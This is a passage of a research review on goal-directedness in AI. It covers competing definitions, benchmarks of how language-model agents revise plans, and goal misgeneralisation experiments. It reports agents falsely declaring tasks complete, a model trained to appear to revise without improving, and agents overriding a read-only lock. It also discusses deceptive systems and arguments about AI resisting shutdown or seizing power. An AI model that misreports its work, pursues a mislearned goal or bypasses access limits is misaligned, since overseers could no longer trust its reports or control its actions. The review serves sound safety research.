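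The criteria disagree most about the incompetent planner. With equal stakes at every junction, its MEG is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 + ln 2, or about 0.02 per junction, which is 3% of the maximum. After 100 junctions, its turns are about 7.5 times as probable under the goal of reaching Mill Lane as under coin-tossing. A perfect courier passes that ratio at its third junction. Yet the planner's score relative to ability is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 1, because it does as well as its bad map allows.

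The gap comes from how each criterion treats beliefs. Dennett attributes beliefs as well as desires, so an observer with a copy of the old map could predict every turn. MEG is based on the actual streets, so turns that follow from the planner's false beliefs count as mistakes. Neither result is wrong, but a low MEG would be a poor reason to trust this courier, because a new map would quickly make it as effective as the third courier at pursuing the same goal it already had.

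The score relative to ability doesn't apply to the three systems at the top of the table, because it requires an evaluator to test each part of a task separately. An evaluator can do this with a language model, for example by asking it to estimate the height of a single block, but not with a recording, which can only play.

The row for the language-model agent is the least certain. Xu and Rivera note that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings, and Kosoy's is the clearest case. It is also unclear what to look for inside the model. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes a clean agent as one whose goal is separate from the machinery that works out how to achieve it. A messy agent has a mix of habits and partial motives that together produce behaviour that can be predicted fairly well from a goal. Such an agent could do well under the intentional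 stance or MEG even if a researcher searched its network for a stored objective and found none.

### Where flexibility fits

The causal test makes flexibility a defining condition of goal-directedness. Ngo treats it as one of six traits, so a system can be weak in it and still strong in others.

Under the intentional stance, flexibility is a consequence of goal-directedness. Dennett expected that a system with rich enough senses would notice if it were moved to new surroundings and would settle into a state that worked there. This only follows if the system does notice the change. A courier with an outdated map will drive up to a flooded bridge, but that failure is evidence of a false belief, not of a missing goal. Flexibility is also a consequence under Kosoy's definition, because a policy that adapts scores higher on average across the many worlds its beliefs allow. One could still count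 a rigid policy as goal-directed by attributing to it near-certainty about a single world, but the definition penalizes beliefs that specific.

MEG does not account for flexibility unless the evaluator adds disturbances. The score relative to ability cancels flexibility out, because the Blocksworld researchers disturbed both the separate building test and the full task. A model that recovered equally badly in both could score 1 with almost no plan flexibility.

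So an agent that revises its plans well meets the main requirement of the causal test and shows one of Ngo's traits, but its score relative to ability may be unchanged.

### What the definition is for

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to the method behind the five tests. He would look for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If there isn't one, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. He suggested starting from a model case, a system that represents a possible future, evaluates plans by how well they would bring it about, and acts on the result. Other systems would count as goal-directed if they were similar in the relevant respects. To decide which respects are relevant, people would have to explain why they want to know whether a system is goal-directed.

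Shah similarly thought that the five tests might help in the search for definitions, but he would choose the definition that made the argument for risk strongest. He worried that under a definition based on prediction, the argument would apply to too many things. Many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, but that is no reason to think laptops will seize power.

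Shimi had tried working backwards from the arguments and given up. He took Omohundro's argument that an AI would try to improve itself and looked for the property it relied on. He found only the premise that a goal-directed system does things that make it better at reaching its goal, which was the idea he wanted to define. He also thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no concept could make the arguments work. He preferred to make precise the cluster of ideas people already use, then check whether the arguments hold for it. He expected them to hold, but would count it as strong evidence against them if they didn't.

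Working backwards from an argument to the traits it requires seems more productive than Shimi found it. The argument that an AI would resist being switched off requires more than a wish to do better, so it doesn't apply to the courier with the map. Ngo arrived at several of the traits he lists this way, including self-awareness, which isn't part of the everyday idea of having a goal.

Kokotajlo also feared that testing definitions against intuition would rule out some that work well for the arguments about risk. Shimi agreed that a definition could drop some of the intuitions if it served those arguments. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about the order in which to do the work.

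Ngo's disagreement was about what a definition should help to predict. Some definitions help to predict what an existing system will do from its past behaviour, while others help to predict what a system will be like from how developers train it, before anyone has observed it. Ngo thought the second kind more important for three reasons. There was no AGI to observe. A deceptive system's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its future behaviour. And if developers build something dangerous, they will need to know what in its training produced the goal so that they can avoid producing it again.

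The lack of systems to observe matters less than it did in 2021, because researchers can now study a great deal of behaviour in language-model agents, but the other reasons still hold. Shimi replied that researchers could also check whether a network meets a definition by inspecting the network, which might expose a deceptive system without any theory of training. Ngo accepted that his division had left this out.

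Ngo also doubted that a formal definition exists. Nobody has one for tables or democracy, so people treat each as a cluster of traits and ask which traits are useful to include. He wanted to study systems that could be built rather than philosophers' thought experiments such as Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. The courier with a complete lookup table is a small version of Blockhead. Such a table could be built for a town with 20 roads but not for the range of situations a language model faces, so the case that most divides behavioural from cognitive criteria may never arise in practice. Partial lookup tables will arise, however, because a trained network can mix memorised responses with real planning.

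### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard reject the assumption, shared by most of these researchers, that a good enough definition would let someone measure how goal-directed a system is. They think such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their arguments are variations on the example of the mouse in the grid.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and MEG is 0 for every policy. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so in a sense all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That reply is weak if MEG measures evidence, because a score of 0 then means that the mouse's moves provide no evidence that it is pursuing cheese. But the case does show a weakness in MEG. A mouse that searches every corner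 for cheese that isn't there surely has a goal, yet it scores no higher than a sleeping mouse. The causal test does better, since an experimenter can put cheese in the grid, let the mouse learn about it, and see whether its policy changes.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on falling in, all policies earn the same utility and MEG is again 0. If the evaluator also distinguishes falling in from the left and from the right, MEG can rise. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Measuring performance relative to ability, which they suggest might deal with this case and with a stone that can't move, gives 0/0 for both because the random, actual and best possible results are all the same. Having no score seems about right for a stone.

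Their argument about the grain of goals is more serious. Besides asking whether a mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, they ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. A formal measure can compare two such goals once somebody has named them. Suppose that in half of all trials there is cheddar on one side and nothing on the other, and in the rest there is brie on one side and nothing on the other. Three mice always go to the cheddar, but respond to brie differently:

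| What the mouse does when there is brie | MEG for "any cheese" | MEG for "cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to it | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moves at random | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Never sees any, because every trial uses cheddar | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The brie trials separate the two goals, which no measure of behaviour could do without them. The same method works for a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow, an example Rajcic and Søgaard use to argue that a goal needn't be fully represented inside the system. An experimenter can dye the cheese blue and see whether the mouse still goes to it. But no formula supplies the list of goals worth separating, and MEG doesn't show when the list is too short.

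The last example has two mice. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. If the first heads away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do in turn. In a causal diagram, each decision affects the other, and this loop prevents the usual calculation of probabilities.

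Part of this problem comes from the set-up. If the mice move simultaneously, neither can see the other's move before choosing its own, so the loop is between their policies, not their moves. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by permitting loops among the mechanisms behind events, though not among the events themselves. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. An evaluator can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and calculate the other's MEG as usual, though the result holds only against that opponent.

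The amount of computation required is a harder problem to avoid. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to find equilibria grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that methods in which one agent models another's beliefs have a similar problem. Exact calculation may be far out of reach for an AI agent that negotiates with people and other agents. That limits what anyone can measure, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

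Rajcic and Søgaard claim more broadly that a measurement reveals a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to describe it. This seems correct for MEG and for *Agents and Devices*, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame can still be wrong about how fast a van is going. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

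They prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first attributing goals to the agents. They acknowledge that such simulations could become outdated as people find new uses for the agents. Another difficulty is that persistence is always towards something. Lee and McShea could count a person's moves in the right direction only because they knew where the heat source was. Anyone who scores persistence in a simulation also has to name a candidate goal and decide how finely to describe it.

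## How well current AI agents revise their plans

When a task has an automatic test of success, the test defines the goal and the level of detail at which it is described. An experimenter can then keep the goal fixed, break the agent's usual way of reaching it, and count how often the agent still succeeds. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* with seven language models working as terminal agents, which type commands into a computer and read the output.

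### Finding an assumption and breaking it

Suppose an agent has to save a report in a directory called /workspace. The instructions don't say that the directory accepts new files, but the agent's usual method depends on it. Someone then makes the directory read-only without telling the agent. The save fails, and the agent has to work out why and fix the problem, for example by restoring write access. The task and the test of success stay the same.

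Singh and colleagues start from solutions that worked, because a random change to the computer would rarely affect anything the agent relies on. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 at every stage. GPT-5.5 first attempts the ordinary task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them about which files exist, which tools work, what the agent may do and what its commands will cause. It proposes changes that would each make one of these assumptions false, and builds the most workable ones.

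Each change must make the original reference solution fail while still allowing a revised one to succeed. Making /workspace read-only, for example, would not qualify if the reference solution never wrote to it or if the task became impossible. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts. Every successful attempt must show the model dealing with the change, and none of the eight may involve cheating.

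The final test sets contain 345 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks, drawn from the existing collections Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. Although the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's attempts, other models rarely avoided the changes by working differently. Each model used the altered part of the system in more than 90% of its runs on the changed tasks and bypassed it in at most 2.7% of its successes.

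### How far success fell

Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate on three versions of a task: the ordinary one, the changed one, and the changed one with a sentence in the instructions that discloses the change but gives no advice. From these they calculate

adaptation gap = ordinary − changed

recovery fraction = (disclosed − changed) / (ordinary − changed)

Suppose an agent saves its report in 90% of ordinary runs, in 60% of runs with the read-only directory, and in 81% of runs when the instructions mention that the directory is read-only. The adaptation gap is 30 percentage points. Disclosure recovers 21 of them, so the recovery fraction is 0.7.

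The table gives each model's success rate (%) on the ordinary tasks and then on the changed ones, averaged over five runs per task.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
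| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. On the Endless Terminals tasks, telling the models about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models.

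The gap alone is a poor way to rank models, because a model with a low starting score can't drop by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 dropped 14 points and GPT-5.4-mini dropped 29. But Mistral-Large-3 started at 21%, so it lost about two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost well under half.

### Why a better model can adapt worse

Success on the ordinary Endless Terminals tasks roughly predicts success on the changed ones. The same four models did best on both, but in a different order. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones.

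A model can do well on an ordinary task by typing the usual commands correctly. In the changed version, those commands fail or appear to work but produce the wrong result, so success depends on what the model does next. After GPT-5.4-mini retried a failed method, it retried again at the next step half the time, compared with 6% for Kimi-2.6. It was also more likely to declare the task finished right after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

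In one task, for example, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background, which it did with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. In the changed environment, nohup failed to launch the server, though launching it without nohup still worked. In one run, the model read the log, saw that nohup was the problem and left it out. In another, it kept trying variations that all used nohup and never got a server running.

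More reasoning before each action helps some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, a much larger gain than on ordinary tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse above that.

### Between the error and the fix

To find out where runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. The labels mark whether the agent had recognised a problem, diagnosed its cause, and revised its strategy.

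| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed trouble equally often, and nearly all the difference between them arose afterwards. Grok-4.20 lost about 25 points between noticing and diagnosing, and another 8 between diagnosing and revising, so its main difficulty was working out what had gone wrong. Both models completed the task more often when they revised their strategy after diagnosing the problem than when they revised it without a diagnosis. The completion rates were 96% and 68% for GPT-5.5, and 64% and 20% for Grok-4.20.

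The comparison isn't quite fair to Grok-4.20, which ran without a reasoning mode while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. That difference can't fully explain the gap between them, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks. Another minor weakness is that GPT-5.5 labelled its own runs, although the labelling instructions required visible evidence for each stage.

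A run reaches the "revised" stage only if the new strategy gets past the obstacle. An agent that tries three sensible alternatives, all of which fail, counts as not having revised. The 47.1% therefore understates how often Grok-4.20 changed its approach, and it partly measures how good the new approach was.

Some changes gave no error message. In one task, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as ERROR. The changed environment stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, looked at the raw bytes and recognised the encoding. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also treated the zeros as suspicious in one run, but it repeated the search and then reported that the words weren't there.

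### What the gap measures

The adaptation gap could reflect a lack of flexibility, or the changed tasks could simply be harder. It almost certainly reflects both.

Some changes add work. In one ordinary task, the agent has to repair a broken package installer. In the changed version, it also has to find a setting that stops the installer from looking for packages. Even a perfectly flexible agent would fail this version more often, because there is more to get wrong. In the disclosed condition, the agent knows about the change from the start, so it has no failed plan to abandon. On average, more than a quarter of the gap remained in that condition, which gives a rough idea of how much the added work matters.

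The part that disclosure recovers also reflects more than flexibility. Disclosure spares the agent from noticing the change, diagnosing it and reworking a half-finished plan, and only the reworking is plan revision in the narrow sense. An agent may stick to its old plan because it can't work out what changed, not because it is unwilling to adapt. The Blocksworld score from the previous experiments on willingness is meant to subtract this kind of inability, but the adaptation gap includes it. A better test of flexibility would pair each changed task with an equally hard one in which the usual method still worked.

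The size of the gap also does not indicate how often agents fail in ordinary use. AGNI keeps only changes that make the reference solution fail, and the researchers chose test pairs with a mixture of mild and severe changes. A different mixture would have given a different average. AGNI also excludes any change that GPT-5.5 never managed to handle as of mid-2026. The changes are fairly realistic. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated 72% of them as things that happen in real systems, such as a common configuration change or a known type of fault.

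Some failures look more like giving up. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B had to produce exactly three files, one for each software release in a list. The changed list repeated its header line, so the model's script made a fourth file. The model counted four files, attributed the extra one to a blank line, and tried to delete a file that didn't exist. It then counted four files again and still declared the task complete. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call this inflexibility or a lack of persistence.

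AGNI also does not assess whether the agent should have got past the obstacle. It counts restoring write access to /workspace as a good adaptation, which is correct if the directory became read-only by accident but may not be if an administrator locked it on purpose. The method rejects attempts to cheat the grader, but Singh and colleagues mention testing whether agents respect access boundaries only as a possible extension. AGNI cannot replace outcome devaluation either, because it changes only the route to the result and never the result's value.

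### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train plan flexibility into a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The table shows its success on Endless Terminals tasks that it had not seen in training.

| Training | Ordinary tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the computer's output | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 |
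| Half ordinary and half changed, from different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Each task in both an ordinary and a changed version | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| The same, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Ordinary training mostly taught the model to do familiar tasks in familiar conditions. Replacing half the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled its success rate on new changed tasks and barely lowered it on ordinary ones. The gap column is again misleading on its own, because the model trained on paired versions succeeds four times as often as the untrained model when something has changed, yet their gaps are nearly the same.

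ECHO, the method in the output prediction row, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print after each command. Without any changed environments in training, it raised the success rate on changed tasks to 26.3%, close to what training on changed environments achieved. This result deserves more attention than Singh and colleagues give it in their comparison of general training methods. It fits the theorems of Richens and Everitt, in which an agent that copes with many changes must have learned how its environment works, but one result on a small model is weak support.

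In the last row, the model had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Three further schemes added rewards for particular patterns of labelled actions. Two of them raised success on changed tasks only slightly, from 37.9% to 38.0% and 38.8%, though they helped somewhat more on ordinary tasks. The third, which rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, taught it to appear to revise without improving its results. The share of failures that it followed with a diagnosis or revision rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

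It is unclear how far these gains extend. The test tasks were new, but the same pipeline produced the changes in both training and testing. On TB-Lite, a different and harder set, training on paired versions raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### Switching tools and making new plans

When a tool fails and another is available, recent models usually switch. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave 12 models 300 half-finished tasks in which an important tool had just returned an error, and added a substitute to the list of tools. GPT-5 chose the substitute 76.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 78.0%. The older GPT-4o chose it only 42.3% of the time and more often did something else entirely. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. Some errors are temporary, so one retry can be reasonable, and the switching rate slightly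 underrates the models. But the test is in one way easier than AGNI, which doesn't list a replacement tool.

Sun and colleagues distinguish reacting to the latest result from looking several steps ahead. All 12 models became less accurate when they had to choose the next two or three actions instead of one. Self-review also affected the two skills differently. When the model InternVL3.5-241B checked its own work against a list of common errors, the share of its complete plans that were correct rose from 22.0% to 51.3%. For single next steps, the same kind of review lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 72.0%, apparently because the model changed choices that had been right.

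Even good plans fail if the agent can't carry them out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) splits the work of web agents into planning, execution and replanning, using 104 tasks on live websites. One task was to find the nearest branch of a shop and save it as the user's home store. When GPT-5-nano received a plan based on experts' notes, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page.

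One round of replanning substantially improved the agent's results. After the agent had explored a site and failed, its new plans looked less like the human ones but were easier to carry out, presumably because it now knew what the site allowed. However, a separate check detected failed steps and triggered the replanning. The AGNI agents had to recognize for themselves that a step had failed and that they needed a new plan, and several of them got this wrong. Aghzal and colleagues tested only small, cheap models from 2025, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained very little from replanning.

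### Whether agents follow their plans at all

Revising a plan implies that the plan was guiding the agent's actions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time, with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The models did so in about 22% to 45% of runs on household, web and coding tasks, except for one model that did so in only 12% of its coding runs. They followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but to at most 21% of plans with six or seven.

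The check does not show whether a departure from the plan was a sensible response to something the agent discovered. It is also imprecise, with only modest agreement with two human judges, though the judges agreed with each other no better.

Other results from the same study suggest that most of the departures weren't improvements. Oota and colleagues also built a version that forced the agent to carry out a fixed plan. On the household and coding tasks, all three models did at least slightly better with this version than when they were free to depart from a plan. Gemma-4-26B's success rate on the household tasks rose from 15% to 52%. But the two versions differ in other ways, and on one set of web tasks two of the three models did better with the version that allowed departures, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

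A third version revised the remaining plan after every step. If revision were always useful, it should have beaten the fixed plan everywhere:

| Success rate (%) | Household, fixed plan | Household, revised plan | Coding, fixed plan | Coding, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6 | 63.3 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.0 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 51.5 | 55.0 | 24.7 | 17.0 |

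Revision helped all three models with household tasks, where an agent often has to search several rooms for an object. On the coding tasks, revision made two of the three worse. A model that can't judge whether its plan is working may do better by finishing that plan.

### A grid that keeps changing

AGNI makes one change before the agent starts, whereas *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) makes changes throughout the task. The agent had to collect three keys in a grid and leave through a door. It saw only the squares around it, and some of those were misreported. Hazards spread, the agent might jump to another square every 50 steps, and the reliability and cost of its actions changed at intervals.

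The best of five models won 50% of games on a 6-by-6 grid, 42% on an 8-by-8 grid and 38% on a 10-by-10 grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the models' ranking changed with grid size. With only 50 games per size, much of that change could be due to luck. On the smallest grid, the top two models were one game apart.

Their main results also lack a version of the game in which nothing changes, so it is unclear how many losses came from failing to adapt and how many from the difficulty of finding three keys with a restricted view. On the smallest grid, the four strongest models' wins typically took 23 to 43 steps, so many must have come before the first jump. The study does show that these models often fail when several kinds of uncertainty combine, but AGNI's paired tasks are much better evidence about plan flexibility.

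### Newer models and real work

The strongest model in the AGNI tests, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, and newer models have overtaken it. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing, so the AGNI figures probably understate how well the best current agents revise their plans. However, because the games are unfamiliar, ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether an agent can give up an established method, as AGNI does by deliberately breaking one that has always worked.

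In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The group's staff do these tasks regularly, such as planning a research project, and the group holds the models to the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models met the standard for an employee. A month earlier, Hong and colleagues had reported that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

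These results cover whole jobs, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from failing to revise a plan. But such work requires a kind of revision that most AGNI tasks don't test. A weak research plan produces no error message, so the agent has to judge for itself that its first version isn't good enough.

GPT-5.5 faced a similar test in an AGNI task to build a login service. The service could be built without errors, but a changed setting made it crash on startup. In one run, the model built the service, confirmed that the file existed and stopped. In another, it launched the service, read the error, corrected the setting and tested a login before finishing.

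## Whether the goal stays the same in a new environment

Tests like AGNI score a run by its result, so an agent that gives up halfway and one that skilfully builds the wrong thing both get zero, and both widen the adaptation gap. These are very different failures, because only the second agent will keep working.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new environment competently pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, where it can no longer do anything sensible there. Their experiments were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in trained agents.

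### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places.

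The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They collected it somewhat more often than they would have collected an invisible coin by accident, so it may have slightly influenced where they went. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result.

The agents could have been trying to go right or trying to reach the wall. Langosco's group tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "go right". But these agents also have a critic, a component that estimates how many points are still to come and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference to them.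 The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same training, so researchers who look inside a network for its goal may find more than one.

The same thing happened in other games:

| What the training rewarded | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese was somewhere else | Went to the top right corner |
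| Reaching a yellow line | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys, when keys were scarce | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

Choosing the gem isn't clearly a mistake, since nobody had told the agent whether colour or shape mattered. The agent's behaviour with the keys is more clearly a mistake, and it resembles GPT-OSS-20B's detours for a key that opened nothing.

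An agent with the wrong goal can pass a test of goal-directedness. Langosco and colleagues applied the method from *Agents and Devices* to simulated paths through a grid. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a system that always went to the goal's old position and to one that went to the real goal. It gave a probability of 0.07 to a system that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere.

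### Why good marks in training settle nothing

While the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that wants coins and an agent that wants to go right earn the same points in every level. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the utility function that training rewards, Ũ some other utility function, and S the set of conditions that occur in training. Training is ambiguous between the two if

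Best(U, σ) = Best(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

where Best(U, σ) is the set of policies that earn the most U under conditions σ.

The ambiguity is harmless if the two goals also agree everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that under some conditions outside S, every policy that is best for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U. They prove that if a training method might produce any of the agents that perform perfectly in training, it might produce one that pursues Ũ when conditions change. This follows because an agent that pursues Ũ also performs perfectly in training.

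The result shows that training might produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not how often it does. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the agents that would get full marks than others, and in CoinRun training reliably produced one with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that are simpler to recognise than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, and "go right" is about as simple as a goal can be.

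Friedl's group is mainly concerned with honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every piece correctly. A system with the goal "say whether the code is correct" then gets the same marks as one with the goal "say what the engineer would say". The two goals lead to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is where the system would be most useful. If the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, training favors the wrong goal, because only a system that copies those mistakes gets full marks.

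If two goals fit the training levels equally well, developers can make training favour one by including cases where the goals differ. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. Shah's group varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without rewards there and came to pursue the coin. This approach requires a chance to practise in the new environment.

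Breaking the tie isn't always enough. In the maze with the cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner. Even when the region is small, going to the corner no longer earns full reward, but the agents kept using the corner as their guide until the region was quite large, presumably because it was still a good enough guess. The remedy also depends on developers suspecting the tie, and like whoever wrote the table of detours, they can only cover the cases they think of.

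### What an observer can infer

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well someone who has watched a system for years could predict its behaviour in new conditions without knowing how it works. Their assumptions are generous to the observer. The system has some causal model of the world, always chooses what that model predicts will be best, and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer also knows what the system is trying to achieve.

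Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure and the others don't. A helps types 3 and 4, and B helps types 1, 2 and 4, so the system prescribes B. It then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Past cases don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to A or B with good blood pressure, and two models that fit all the records equally well disagree about it:

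| | Helped by A | Helped by B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients, by either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New clinic, by the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New clinic, by the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which model the system has, so can't predict what it will prescribe.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for when an observer can rule out at least one choice the system might make in a new environment. The test is easier to meet if the new condition was already common in the old environment, or if the observer has watched the system in several environments. But if the observer knows only that something about certain variables will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice.

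The analysis so far assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. If the system may have learned a substitute for the intended goal, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, past behaviour again rules out nothing. Knowing how they are related helps a little. Suppose that whenever a test shows a patient is healthy, the system's own idea of health agrees at least 90% of the time. Without a substitute goal, the observer could be sure that the system doesn't expect B to be worse than A by more than 40 percentage points. With a substitute related in this way, the limit rises to 64 points, and with no known relation it rises to 100, the largest difference possible.

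These are worst-case results for an observer who sees only the system's behaviour. A developer also knows how the system was trained, which helps a good deal.

### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to find an object in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. There were 12 objects, each with a different combination of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus sign or ring). The reward was 1 point for reaching the right object and −0.1 for any other move.

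Twelve agents learned to pursue one object each. The researchers then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy to pursue one of the red or black objects as a second goal, producing 96 more agents. Another 190 agents had a worthless second object in the maze during at least part of their training. Each training stage lasted three million steps.

The researchers then tested all 298 agents on choices that their training had not prepared them for. For example, training an agent to look only for red crosses doesn't determine what it should do when it faces a blue cross and a red ring. In each test, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, which included green objects and objects in two new shapes.

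The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that an agent's choice between two objects depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on red crosses mostly went to crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly went to red objects.

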